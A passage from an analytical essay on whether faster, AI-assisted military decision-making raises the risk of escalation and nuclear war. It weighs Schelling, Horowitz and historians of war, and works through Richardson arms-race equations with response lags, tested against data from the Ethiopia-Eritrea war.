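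On this view, the number of weapons matters less than how well they would survive an attack. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, facing an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. If the country owns 200, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it owns 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. An arms race that Richardson's equations would classify as a runaway can therefore make a crisis safer. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly the United States and the Soviet Union would fare, with their forces at the time, if they struck first or waited. They found no undue instability, but warned that cutting the number of weapons without better protecting the rest might increase it.

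### Pressure to match a faster rival

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) extended Schelling's concern to automated forces. An aircraft or air-defence battery that reacts in a fraction of a second will win some engagements against one that waits for a person. Horowitz and colleagues expect these small advantages to add up to a faster tempo across a campaign, which slower opponents would have to match. Some Chinese scholars call the end point a "battlefield singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation may be useful when only one side has it but harmful when both do. Similarly, each of Schelling's two sides had good reason to make its warning system more sensitive, but both were worse off afterwards.

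Some of the best evidence that this pressure exists comes from people who favour faster decisions. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that acting at the tempo of AI brings more advantage than the slow growth of international norms. She wants command systems that let people exercise authority at machine speed, but she would keep a person directly in control of decisions that risk escalation. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, is more worried. He writes in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that, under operational pressure, human judgment is increasingly treated as a bottleneck to remove.

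The pressure can also act quickly, because software enters service much faster than ships or aircraft. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that Project Maven, an American programme to find objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, send out updates within days. A government that sees a rival's new software may therefore feel it has to respond in months, before it has rewritten its doctrine or trained its operators. But Kreps is concerned with how well armies fight, and rushed fielding doesn't by itself show that states will escalate.

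Canavan's model suggests a limit to the danger. With five warheads per vulnerable missile, doing nothing gives each side a loss of 0.38, because he assumes that each wants to damage the other. Striking first reduces that loss to 0.33, but striking second raises it to 0.74. Trying to strike first is therefore better than waiting only if a side's chance of being first is above 88%. If neither knows who would be faster, both do better to hold back, so in this model a close race for speed is less dangerous than a clear lead.

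The claim about competitive pressure would look wrong if militaries watched a rival automate, kept their own human checks, and suffered no serious losses as a result. Nuclear bombers may provide a test. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted people aboard America's new B-21. If the United States still keeps crews on its nuclear bombers after a rival has built an uncrewed one, that will be stronger evidence against the claim.

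### Fewer points at which a person can stop

Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event leads directly to the next, with little time or opportunity to intervene. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation tends to tighten this coupling. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but both could reportedly retarget their whole arsenals in about ten seconds. Russian missiles reportedly reverted to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. This arrangement probably made both governments more comfortable about no longer targeting each other. It also meant that an accidental Russian launch could have hit the United States without further human action.

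Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can recognise an error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators later described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Patriot crews at least had the contrary evidence in front of them. In Talbert's "triage trap", software discards the alternatives before the commander sees any. The commander gets one highlighted building and a few minutes of aircraft fuel, and approves the target without knowing that analysts might have preferred another one or no strike at all. Screen design can make this worse, because most people will approve a target if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

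Talbert also describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a man leaving by a side door with his head down. The system had given that camera feed a low priority. A later sensor reading suggested he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Slack in the process let the analyst catch the error, which required both access to the discarded footage and time to watch it.

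Researchers could test the argument by comparing people who have seconds to review a machine's recommendations with people who have minutes. If both groups rejected the same share of bad recommendations, the shorter review time would matter little. Such comparisons require records of what the software recommended and why. Kreps advises militaries to attach a time, model version and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation, because investigators often can't reconstruct how a decision came about.

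### Systems that have never met

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to each other's orders. Critics of autonomous weapons coined the term "flash war" by analogy with this "flash crash". In a flash war, two automated forces respond to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a serious battle before anyone in authority understands it.

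Suppose two automated systems each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received, and every answer takes two seconds. After 30 answers, or about a minute, the force is more than 200 times its starting level. If people made the same choices but took two hours over each, reaching that level would take two and a half days. The rule is equally reckless in both cases, but the slower pace gives a president time to telephone the other side.

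Each system's designers may write a sensible rule and still be unable to predict the result, because they can't test it against the rival's secret software. Even familiar systems fail in untested conditions. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons could interact unexpectedly with an adversary's systems, and that a strike or cyber tool might hit a command network that also serves nuclear forces. The other side might reasonably take this accident for the start of an attack on its ability to retaliate.

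Allies already have trouble matching their AI systems. Kreps reports that NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Sicily described member states using different confidence thresholds and operating rules. She imagines two allied teams with the same intelligence, one of which fires on the machine's recommendation while the other waits for a person to decide. That would muddle an allied operation, but a commander attacked by an enemy may have no way to tell whether the attack reflects a government's decision or a default setting.

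The flash-war argument rests largely on an analogy with automated trading. Trading programs were allowed to buy and sell all day, whereas a weapon can be given limited ammunition, confined to a fixed area and restricted to self-defense. But an exchange can halt trading and cancel bad trades, and no one has that power over two armies. The argument would weaken if rival automated systems met repeatedly, in realistic trials or on patrol, and their responses to each other died down without human help. Wargames and experiments with AI models offer some early evidence, but they are a poor substitute for encounters between real systems.

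### Fear of losing quickly

A government that expects to have days to assess a losing battle can leave its nuclear forces alone. If it expects its conventional defences to collapse within hours, it may worry about losing its command system before it recognises defeat. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such a government may put its nuclear forces on higher alert, automate parts of the launch process, give field commanders authority to fire, or adopt a doctrine of pre-emption. Launch on warning is attractive for the same reason. These steps protect against a sudden defeat, but they also give the rival a better reason to strike early.

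China shows some signs of this concern. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about failing to detect an attack than about a false alarm, because they doubt their early-warning systems would catch a sudden strike on their nuclear forces. China is investing in AI decision support partly to identify such a strike sooner. In terms of the earlier example, its officials are inclined to accept weaker evidence of an attack. They wouldn't necessarily launch on that evidence, and better sensors could also make them calmer.

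A government that believes its nuclear forces are vulnerable may raise its alert level even if they are not. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will soon let anyone destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. An attacker would have to find, follow and hit every missile submarine at almost the same time, while the defender used decoys and jamming.

The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and warn Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched the leaders' suspicions, and the program's assessments then reinforced those suspicions. Many of the leaders were engineers by training, which may have made them trust its numbers more. The feedback came from biased reporting, so a slower computer would have produced the same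 assessments.

The strongest evidence against this part of the case would be a nuclear-armed state that fell well behind a rival in automated conventional forces, believed it might lose quickly, and still did not change its alert levels or launch authority. A state that was confident it could retaliate would be a weaker test, because Schelling, like Horowitz and colleagues, expects such a state to wait.

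## The case that political choice matters more and that automation can buy time

Schelling's householder and burglar both want the burglar to leave, but states on the edge of war usually want different things and have for years. Many historians and political scientists therefore think that wars follow from what governments want, and that the speed of their reactions seldom decides whether war breaks out. Other writers accept that speed matters but deny that automation always increases the danger, since a machine that spots a missile launch sooner may give a president longer to think.

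### Wars that somebody chose

In 1941 the sociologist Theodore Abel published *The Element of Decision in the Pattern of War*, a study of 25 major wars. He concluded that leaders had weighed the chances and decided on war well before the fighting began, and that in no case had a surge of emotion caused the decision. If he was right, a general staff that reacts in an hour instead of a day may change when a war starts, but not whether it does.

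Abel looked only at wars, though. Governments sometimes resolve to fight and then don't, and a study that leaves those cases out can't show how much the early decision mattered. A cabinet might resolve in March to fight unless its neighbour backs down, and spend the summer finding out whether the neighbour will. A false report or a hasty mobilisation in July could still determine whether war breaks out.

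Recent scholars have mostly sided with Abel. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) describes an accidental war as one in which a crisis spirals out of control although nobody has decided to fight. Modern research suggests that even the First World War, the standard example, began through deliberate choices. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) finds few conflicts in history that began without policymakers' authorisation, and Dan Reiter counted very few pre-emptive wars.

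These findings depend on what counts as an accident. If an accidental war is one that nobody decided on, accidental wars are almost impossible, because somebody nearly always gives the order. A president who launches missiles because a faulty satellite has reported an attack still makes a deliberate choice, so the resulting war would not count as an accident. Yet this is the kind of war that people who worry about speed have in mind.

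### War as a political process

In *History Teaches*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg treats war as the outcome of a political process that can take years. He thinks arms races matter less than many people suppose, and he doubts that Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" was ever a major problem in international politics. The historical support for the idea of such a fear came from one reading of the July 1914 crisis, and he thinks the evidence doesn't bear that reading out.

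On this account, governments choose each step without necessarily intending the result. Trachtenberg quotes his teacher Raymond Sontag, who said of 1939 that Hitler made a series of diplomatic moves to prepare for a trial of strength he thought was still distant, and that they grew into a world war he had not meant to start. This account allows speed a larger role than Abel does, because governments that move quickly have less chance to notice where they are heading.

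Trachtenberg accepts some of this. In *New Light on 1914?*, a 2017 forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, he says it is "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that would normally have ended in agreement, but adds that the governments were negotiating only because the threat of war had become real. Military preparations can give a rival a reason to compromise by convincing it that a state isn't bluffing. They can also convince it that the state will always be hostile, which is a reason to fight now if the balance of power is turning against it. Nobody can know beforehand which effect will be stronger. Trachtenberg thinks that in 1914 the Russians moved too fast militarily and the British too slowly politically, so the danger lay in the gap between the two.

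Dale Copeland, who replied to Trachtenberg in the same forum, goes further. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, the order of the mobilisations does little to explain the war, and slower ones would have changed little.

### Weapons and aims

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, write that these technologies call into question strategic stability, a condition in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) doubts that the balance of weapons deserves so much attention. He argues that the strategists of the 1950s built their theory on a poor reading of history. They feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor,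 an attack out of nowhere. But the attack on Pearl Harbor grew out of a long quarrel between the United States and Japan over China. For months the United States had been making demands that both governments knew made war very likely, so only the target surprised the Americans.

Gavin also cites the end of the worst superpower crisis over Berlin. In 1963 the United States promised to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. At the time, the United States had a large nuclear advantage, which is dangerous according to the theory of strategic stability. Relations broke down in the later 1970s, after treaties had codified a more stable balance. In terms of Schelling's threshold, the bargain over Germany lowered p, the chance of being attacked, without changing the weapons.

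During that crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy in a 1961 memo that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, not to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later described the flaw. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided that a full first strike made more sense. Gavin takes the memo as a sign that leaders may create danger on purpose. Nitze's sequence is also a runaway spiral, with each side doubling the other's last move, so both explanations can be true of the same crisis.

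Most of the wars that Gavin and Trachtenberg discuss came before the nuclear age, when no state could destroy a great power's main forces within an hour, so those wars can't show how leaders behave with ten minutes to decide. There has been no nuclear war since, but either prudence or luck could explain that. Gavin acknowledges that at least one study, Andrew Szarejko's work on the United States' wars against Native Americans, disputes the view even for older wars.

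Pottinger and Turpin (2024), both former White House officials, insist that accidents don't cause wars. They warn that Taiwan and the United States will signal weakness to China by acting too tentatively if they forget this. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that a technology's effect depends on the geopolitical situation, and expects new technology in American and allied hands to reinforce stability. He may be right if rivals share his view of American aims. Acheson wrongly assumed in 1950 that China saw American aims as he did.

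### Technology as a tool of escalation

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge tested the role of technology more directly in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). She examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology was the main cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Politics and strategy drove escalation, and a government that wanted to escalate might seek weapons that would let it.

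One of her cases is MC 48, the strategy of massive nuclear retaliation that NATO adopted in 1954, when its means of carrying out the threat were still rudimentary. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation as the weapons improved. If the technology had been driving their decisions, they should have grown bolder.

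The review applies her argument to India and Pakistan. In 1999, the year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan launched an operation in the Kargil sector of Kashmir, using an old plan to pursue aims it had held before it developed the bomb. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan in response to an attack at Pulwama, although it didn't yet have the advanced Rafale fighters whose absence its prime minister later regretted. India's wish to punish Pakistan explains the raid better than its equipment does.

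Kargil is weaker evidence than it looks. Pakistan already had the plan and the motive but acted only after its nuclear tests, which is also what one would expect if nuclear weapons had made the risk seem acceptable.

"Sometimes necessary" is also a large concession, because in those cases the escalation would not have happened without the technology, and limits on it could have prevented the escalation. Talmadge also accepts that new weapons can raise the risk of unintended escalation, particularly if leaders come to believe that striking first brings an advantage. According to South Asian Voices, this belief could be more dangerous between India and Pakistan than it was between the superpowers, because they share a contested border and the weaker side feels exposed. Pakistan might fear that India's S-400 air defences and its missile submarine Arihant would let India strike first and weaken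 Pakistan's retaliation. India might be tempted to destroy Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons before they could be used.

### When automation gives people more time

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues for careful automation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), beginning with missile warning. Software that recognises a launch sooner can give leaders back some of the decision time that faster missiles take away. He suggests that leaders with more time could rely less on snap judgment and more on deliberate reasoning.

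How much this helps depends on how good the software is and on what leaders do with the time. In the earlier example, leaders have no time for a second check and strike once they put the chance of an attack above 40%. Suppose new software saves the ten minutes the check needs, but raises false alarms in 20% of cases when no attack is coming, twice the old sensor's rate.

| What leaders have and do | Chance of striking by mistake when no attack is coming |
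|---|---|
| Old sensor, no time for a second check | 10% |
| New software, with the saved time spent on an independent check | 2% |
| New software, with a check that repeats its errors, though leaders think it independent | 20% |
| New software, which leaders trust as much as the old sensor and act on at once | 20% |

With these invented numbers, software that is less accurate than the old sensor still makes a mistaken strike much less likely if leaders use the time it saves to check. If they act at once, or if the check relies on the same flawed data, the software doubles the risk of a mistaken strike.

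The best objection is that governments may use the saved time to move first. A commander with vulnerable missiles gains by launching them eight minutes sooner, and a rival can't tell whether the other side is using the time to think or to prepare a strike. Horowitz claims only that extra time could, in theory, reduce the pressure to decide hastily. This benefit is most plausible where the forces would survive a delay.

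Automation can also make it safer to wait. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues noted that automation can help a launch order get through when an attack has damaged communications. A leader who is sure the order will get through has less reason to give it early, or to let field commanders fire on their own authority. By this reasoning, even Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on launch authority after an attack, could have given leaders who trusted it time to wait out a doubtful warning. But there was a risk that it would pass on the authority by mistake. Rule-based software has made airliners and nuclear power plants more reliable, but it often performs poorly in situations its designers didn't foresee, and a nuclear crisis is likely to be one.

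Uncrewed machines can also lower the stakes of an incident, because losing one leaves no deaths to avenge. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But leaders sometimes show restraint even after a death. CNAS notes that the United States held back in 1962 when Soviet troops shot down one of its spy planes over Cuba and killed the pilot. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which creates more incidents. Researchers have used wargames to test both effects.

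### Who wants to keep control

Horowitz doubts that commanders will hand over much authority to automated systems, because leaders in a war want to keep their options open and militaries want weapons that work, which rules out software with serious safety flaws. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

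A wish for control can also favour automation. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Software leaves fewer people between the ruler and the launch who can refuse. The promises also mainly concern the final decision. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft even though they had the final decision.

### Why confidence in retaliation matters

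Horowitz's central argument is that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability determines how much risk it will take with AI, which offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from the speed and so has no reason to accept the unreliability, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has much more to gain.

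Suppose automating part of the launch process would raise any state's chance of retaliating successfully to 97%. A state that already has a 95% chance would gain two percentage points, while a state with a 40% chance would gain 57 and might accept a risk of accidental launch that the first state would reject.

Horowitz finds this consistent with the behaviour of senior American officials, who trust their second-strike forces and have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. He expects highly vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to be more tempted to use it.

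That prediction is also the main reason the argument isn't very reassuring. A weak nuclear state may automate because it lacks confidence, and one such state is enough for a crisis. Its stronger rival, however safe its own forces are, then has to worry about the weak state's false alarms and may raise its alert level. Horowitz also expects insecure states to be less willing to promise human control, which would limit what confidence-building measures could achieve.

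A rival can also take confidence away. Drones and image-recognition software might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Horowitz still doubts that a disarming strike would work, because launchers found by a drone move before a weapon arrives, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and struggle to communicate. He acknowledges that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average AI researcher expected a machine to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, and it took less than ten. Batteries and underwater communication have not advanced as quickly, so his doubts about submarines are more secure than his doubts about launchers on land.

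Russia fits the argument awkwardly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world and should be confident of retaliating. Yet in 2018 President Putin spoke of an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, known as Poseidon, which could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz explains this by Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible but adds a second cause to the theory. China presents the opposite puzzle. Gavin notes that until quite recently it seemed fairly relaxed about two rivals with far stronger nuclear forces. Confidence evidently doesn't follow from the number of warheads. Researchers need to measure it independently of whether a state has automated, or the argument will fit every case.

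### Too much trust, then too little

Even a secure state can misjudge its software. Horowitz describes a sequence in which people first over-trust a new technology (the automation-bias period), then distrust it (the trust-gap period), and finally reach a calibrated period.

As evidence of over-trust, he cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right. In a study with Lauren Kahn, Horowitz found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it.

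Accidents and disappointments then produce the trust gap. Union generals in the American Civil War kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready, and this probably hurt their army's performance. Similarly, an officer in a warning centre might ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false, and lose the time the software was supposed to save.

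With training and experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz presents this as a rough model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of excessive trust. A serious accident can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He also suggests that a little too much doubt may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

The calibrated period is the weak point of this argument. People learn how far to trust a system by seeing when it is right and wrong. Operators of a missile-warning system will see false alarms, but they may never see a real attack, so they can't learn how often the system would miss one. Developers may also replace the software before its users have learned how far to trust it. And the competitive pressure that Schelling's successors describe would push states to field AI during the automation-bias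 period, when Horowitz thinks it is most dangerous.

### Where the views make different predictions

If speed contributes to escalation, crises over similar stakes should turn violent more often when response times are shorter, and leaders who pulled back should often have used time that a faster opponent would not have given them. If political aims decide the outcome, neither pattern should appear. Instead, what leaders wrote about their aims before a crisis should predict its result better than their warning times do, and a political settlement should reduce the danger even if both sides keep all their fast weapons.

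On the view that the effect depends on what a military automates, equally fast forces should differ in how often they respond by mistake. Mistaken responses should become rarer where machines only detect and sort and people use the minutes saved, but more common where machines also respond, even between governments that want peace. Horowitz's version adds two predictions that historians will be able to check: the nuclear states least sure of their ability to retaliate will automate the most, and over-trust will cause more errors in a system's first years than later.

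## Whether faster reaction destabilises the equations

People who argue about speed often mean different things by "faster". The same moves may follow one another more quickly, each side may respond more strongly, or each side may wait less before responding. In Richardson's equations, these are separate changes with different effects.

In this example, two identical states each have a restraint coefficient a of 1 per year and a reaction coefficient k of 0.9 per year. Grievance adds £5 billion a year to each annual budget, and both budgets settle at £50 billion. These numbers are invented, and the results that follow are new worked examples, except for the published formula for a lag that affects both terms.

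Any disturbance to this balance is a mixture of two basic forms. In the first, both budgets are too high. Restraint pulls each one down at a rate of 1 while fear of the other pushes it up at 0.9, so the net rate is only 0.1 and half the excess remains after seven years. In the second, one budget is too high and the other is too low by the same amount. Restraint and fear then both move each budget back towards balance, at a combined rate of 1.9, and half the gap closes in just over four months.

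### The same race at ten times the speed

If everything happens ten times faster, a is 10, k is 9 and the grievance is 50. The race is still stable because ab, at 100, exceeds kl, at 81, and both budgets still settle at £50 billion. A joint excess now halves in about eight months instead of seven years. Leaders have less time to step in but also less need to, because the disturbance dies away without them. Speeding everything up equally is harmful in this sense only if the race was already a runaway, in which case spending reaches any given level ten times sooner.

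If k rises to 1.1 while a stays at 1, the product kl becomes 1.21, which is more than ab, and the budgets grow without limit. The balance point moves to −£50 billion, and the budgets' distance from it doubles about every seven years. Starting from £50 billion, each budget reaches £150 billion after seven years and £350 billion after fourteen.

Many people would also call the second change "reacting faster". The equations partly explain this confusion, because a state can reach the same k with many small, quick additions to its budget or with a few large ones. The race runs away because the additions are too large relative to restraint, and a government could correct that without slowing anything down.

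### When both terms are late

Neither change affects how long a state waits, because Richardson's original equations have no waiting in them. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, added a response lag, written τ, to both terms:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

and likewise for y. Each state now responds to the budgets as they stood τ years ago, both its rival's and its own. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, published in May 2026, the mathematicians Teresa Faria and Anatoliy Martynyuk describe the lag as the time that intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction take.

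Old information causes overshooting. Suppose A's budget is too high and B's too low. A cuts and B builds until they are level, but both are still working from figures that show the old gap, so they carry on. A ends up too low and B too high, and the correction starts again in the other direction. These swings shrink over time if the lag is short and grow if it is long.

The dividing line is easy to find for identical states. Let d be the gap between the two budgets. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

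dd/dt = −(a + k) d(t − τ)

On the dividing line the swings keep a constant size, so try d = cos(ωt). This works when ω = a + k and ωτ = π/2, and the critical lag is therefore

τ = π / (2(a + k))

For states that differ, Faria and Martynyuk give the general formula

τ = π / (4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

which reduces to the simpler one when a = b and k = l. In the example it comes to 0.83 years, or about ten months. If all the rates rise tenfold, it falls to about 30 days.

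Hill's own conditions gave a limit three times as long, or two and a half years here. A lag of two years passes Hill's test, but it is far over the corrected limit, and the swings double in size about every two years.

Lags well below the limit cause no trouble. Faria and Martynyuk also use a stricter condition, that the strength of the response multiplied by the lag stays below about 0.37. In the example, a lag of less than ten weeks meets this condition, and a gap that opens suddenly then closes without overshooting.

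They conclude that when states mistrust each other, slow responses turn balance into fluctuation, and that delaying decisions makes an arms race worse. This is the opposite of the usual fear that faster responses are more dangerous. By their result, a state that cuts its lag from twelve months to six makes the race safer, even though it answers each of its rival's moves sooner.

But whether a lag is long depends on the pace of events. For the race to be stable, (a + k)τ has to stay below π/2. If new technology speeds up the moves tenfold and cuts the lag tenfold, stability is unchanged. If it speeds up the moves but governments take as long as before to notice them, a stable race can become unstable. People can therefore cite this result to argue either for quicker decisions or for a slower exchange.

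Faria and Martynyuk leave open whether more aggressive countries tolerate less delay. In the example, they do. The critical lag falls from 19 months when the states ignore each other to about nine months when k is just under 1. More surprisingly, stronger restraint also shortens the critical lag. Raising a from 1 to 2 reduces it from ten months to six and a half, because a late cut can overshoot as badly as a late build-up.

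### What lies past the limit

Past the limit, swings in Hill's model grow forever. Faria and Martynyuk add terms for hostility that change with the level of arms. If hostility grows more slowly once arsenals are large, the swings can settle into a permanent cycle of build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear. If it grows faster and faster, any disturbance beyond a certain size can send the race out of control.

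Their political interpretation goes further than the mathematics. They describe a reaction-time threshold beyond which peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but the equations show only an unsteady arms race past that threshold.

The historical record also fits this picture poorly. In alternating swings, one side's budget falls while the other's rises, but the budgets of both European blocs rose every year between 1909 and 1913. Real procurement lags are also much longer than ten months. A major American weapon programme now takes 12 years, and with a lag that long the race would be stable only if a + k were below about 0.13 per year. Either real coefficients are that small, or governments respond to announcements and budgets long before the weapons arrive, or the model is wrong. Annual spending totals aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

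### Quick reaction, slow restraint

Hill's model also assumes that a state responds to the burden of its own arms with the same lag as to its rival's weapons. If restraint instead acts at once and only the reaction is late, the race is stable at any lag, provided k is less than a. A late reaction can keep a state responding to an old threat, but it is always weaker than the restraint opposing it. In these equations, then, the lag causes instability by delaying restraint, not by delaying the reaction to a rival.

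The reverse case looks more like what automation might produce. Sensors and software can shorten the time it takes to react to a rival, but they do little to make taxpayers or legislatures object sooner. So let the reaction be instant and leave the restraint late:

dx/dt = ky(t) − ax(t − τ) + g

When both budgets rise together, the critical lag is

τ = arccos(k/a) / √(a² − k²)

which is 1.03 years in the example. With the same lag in both terms, a joint surge becomes unstable only when the lag passes π/(2(a − k)), or 15.7 years. Making the reaction instant, without touching its strength, has cut the safe lag for a joint surge by more than nine-tenths.

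This is because reaction and restraint almost cancel when both budgets are high. If both are equally delayed, they still nearly cancel. If only restraint is delayed, each state reacts to its rival's latest increase but restrains itself according to its own earlier, smaller budget.

If both states suddenly add £1 billion to their budgets and there is no lag, the extra falls to £0.90 billion after a year. If reaction and restraint both lag by a year, it is still £1 billion after a year and about £0.80 billion after three. If reaction is instant but restraint lags by a year, the extra grows to £2.5 billion after a year and peaks at about £4 billion after three years before it starts to fall. If restraint lags by two years instead, the extra reaches £24 billion after four years and eventually doubles about every 14 months, which is much faster than the runaway growth caused by raising k to 1.1.

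| Change to the example | Stable when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every coefficient ten times higher | Always | It doesn't; events only run faster |
| Reaction coefficient raised to 1.1 | Never | Both budgets run away together |
| Reaction and restraint equally late | Lag under about 10 months | Alternating swings; joint surges only past 15.7 years |
| Instant reaction, late restraint | Lag under about 12 months | Joint surges; alternating swings only past 6.2 years |
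| Late reaction, instant restraint | At any lag | It doesn't |

The table also gives a reason not to read too much into the dangerous pairing. Making the reaction instant moves the first point of failure slightly later, from ten months with equal lags to twelve. It also changes the kind of failure from alternating swings to a joint surge. In alternating swings, each side is ahead for a while and then behind, which could tempt the side that is ahead to attack before its advantage passes. In a joint surge, both sides are heavily armed and frightened at the same time. The equations cannot be used to rank these dangers because they leave war out.

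The equations suggest that a restraint acting as quickly as the reaction would remove the instability. Stock exchanges try to achieve roughly this with automatic trading halts, and a fixed ceiling on retaliation could do the same between states.

### A test on a shooting war

So far, x and y have stood for arms budgets, which change over years. To apply the equations to crises, we need variables that change in days. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed using hostility instead of arms. Each side's hostility returns towards a normal level if left alone, and rises in response to the other side's hostility. The stability condition has the same form as Richardson's.

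Beckmann, Gattke and Reimer (2015), in *The Boulding-Richardson Model Revisited*, tested this version on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea (May 1998 to May 2000). They chose this war because only two states fought and, in their view, outsiders played no decisive part. Their data also covered about three years on either side of the war. *A critique of the Richardson equations*, a later working paper by Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, reports the same test with the same results.

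The events came from GDELT, a database that codes news reports into who did what to whom. A standard scale scores each type of act from −10 (most hostile) to 10 (most friendly). Beckmann and colleagues treated each side's total for a day as the change in its hostility, and the running total as its level of hostility. They had to start the running totals at an arbitrary zero.

The running totals were flat before the war, climbed steeply during the fighting and eased after the ceasefire. The climb was uneven, and three campaigns dominated it: Eritrea's attack on the town of Badme in May 1998 and the air war that followed, Ethiopia's offensive of February 1999, and the final Ethiopian attack of May 2000, which cut Eritrea's supply lines. Between these campaigns, the rainy season held up motorised troops. In Richardson's equations hostility rises because it is already high, and they do not produce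 a lull for the rains followed by an offensive that a general staff spent months preparing.

The statistical test was for Granger causality, which means that past values of one series improve the forecast of another. Each side's daily acts helped to predict the other's before, during and after the war. Each side's accumulated hostility also helped to predict the other's acts, but it did not help to predict that side's own later acts in any of the three periods. The model requires this link, because a state whose hostility is far above normal should drift back down. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the data were inconsistent with the equations.

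They found signs of reaction but none of restraint. This is suggestive for an argument about speed, because a race with reaction and no restraint is unstable at any lag. Yet this war ended after a successful offensive and a ceasefire, neither of which is in the model.

The result deserves some caution because the running totals drift instead of fluctuating around a fixed level, which makes tests of this kind less reliable. The totals also give an insult from 1995 full weight in 2000, so they may be a poor measure of how hostile a government felt on a given day. Some of the climb may also reflect the growth in news coverage when a war starts. Beckmann and colleagues accept that the scores could be at fault, but they think the model is more likely to be, because other researchers have used the same scores successfully. They do not apply their criticism to arms races.

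Lowe and Alcock had more success applying the equations to total casualties in Vietnam. A rising total can follow a smooth curve even when the daily decisions behind it do not. The equations may therefore describe the overall course of a war while missing the individual moves, where any effect of reaction speed in a crisis would lie.

Beckmann and colleagues also developed some variants that behave more plausibly. In one, each side responds to the latest change in the other's hostility instead of its level. The conflict then calms down if each side answers an escalation with a smaller one, however quickly hostility fades. A lag in the reaction makes no difference here either, as long as the drift back to normal acts at once. In another variant, each side escalates in steps of limited size, and a stable level always exists. Runaway escalation in the original equations therefore depends partly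 on the response having no ceiling. But these variants also require a side's own hostility to restrain it, and the absence of that link in the Ethiopia-Eritrea data counts against them too.

### War as chaos

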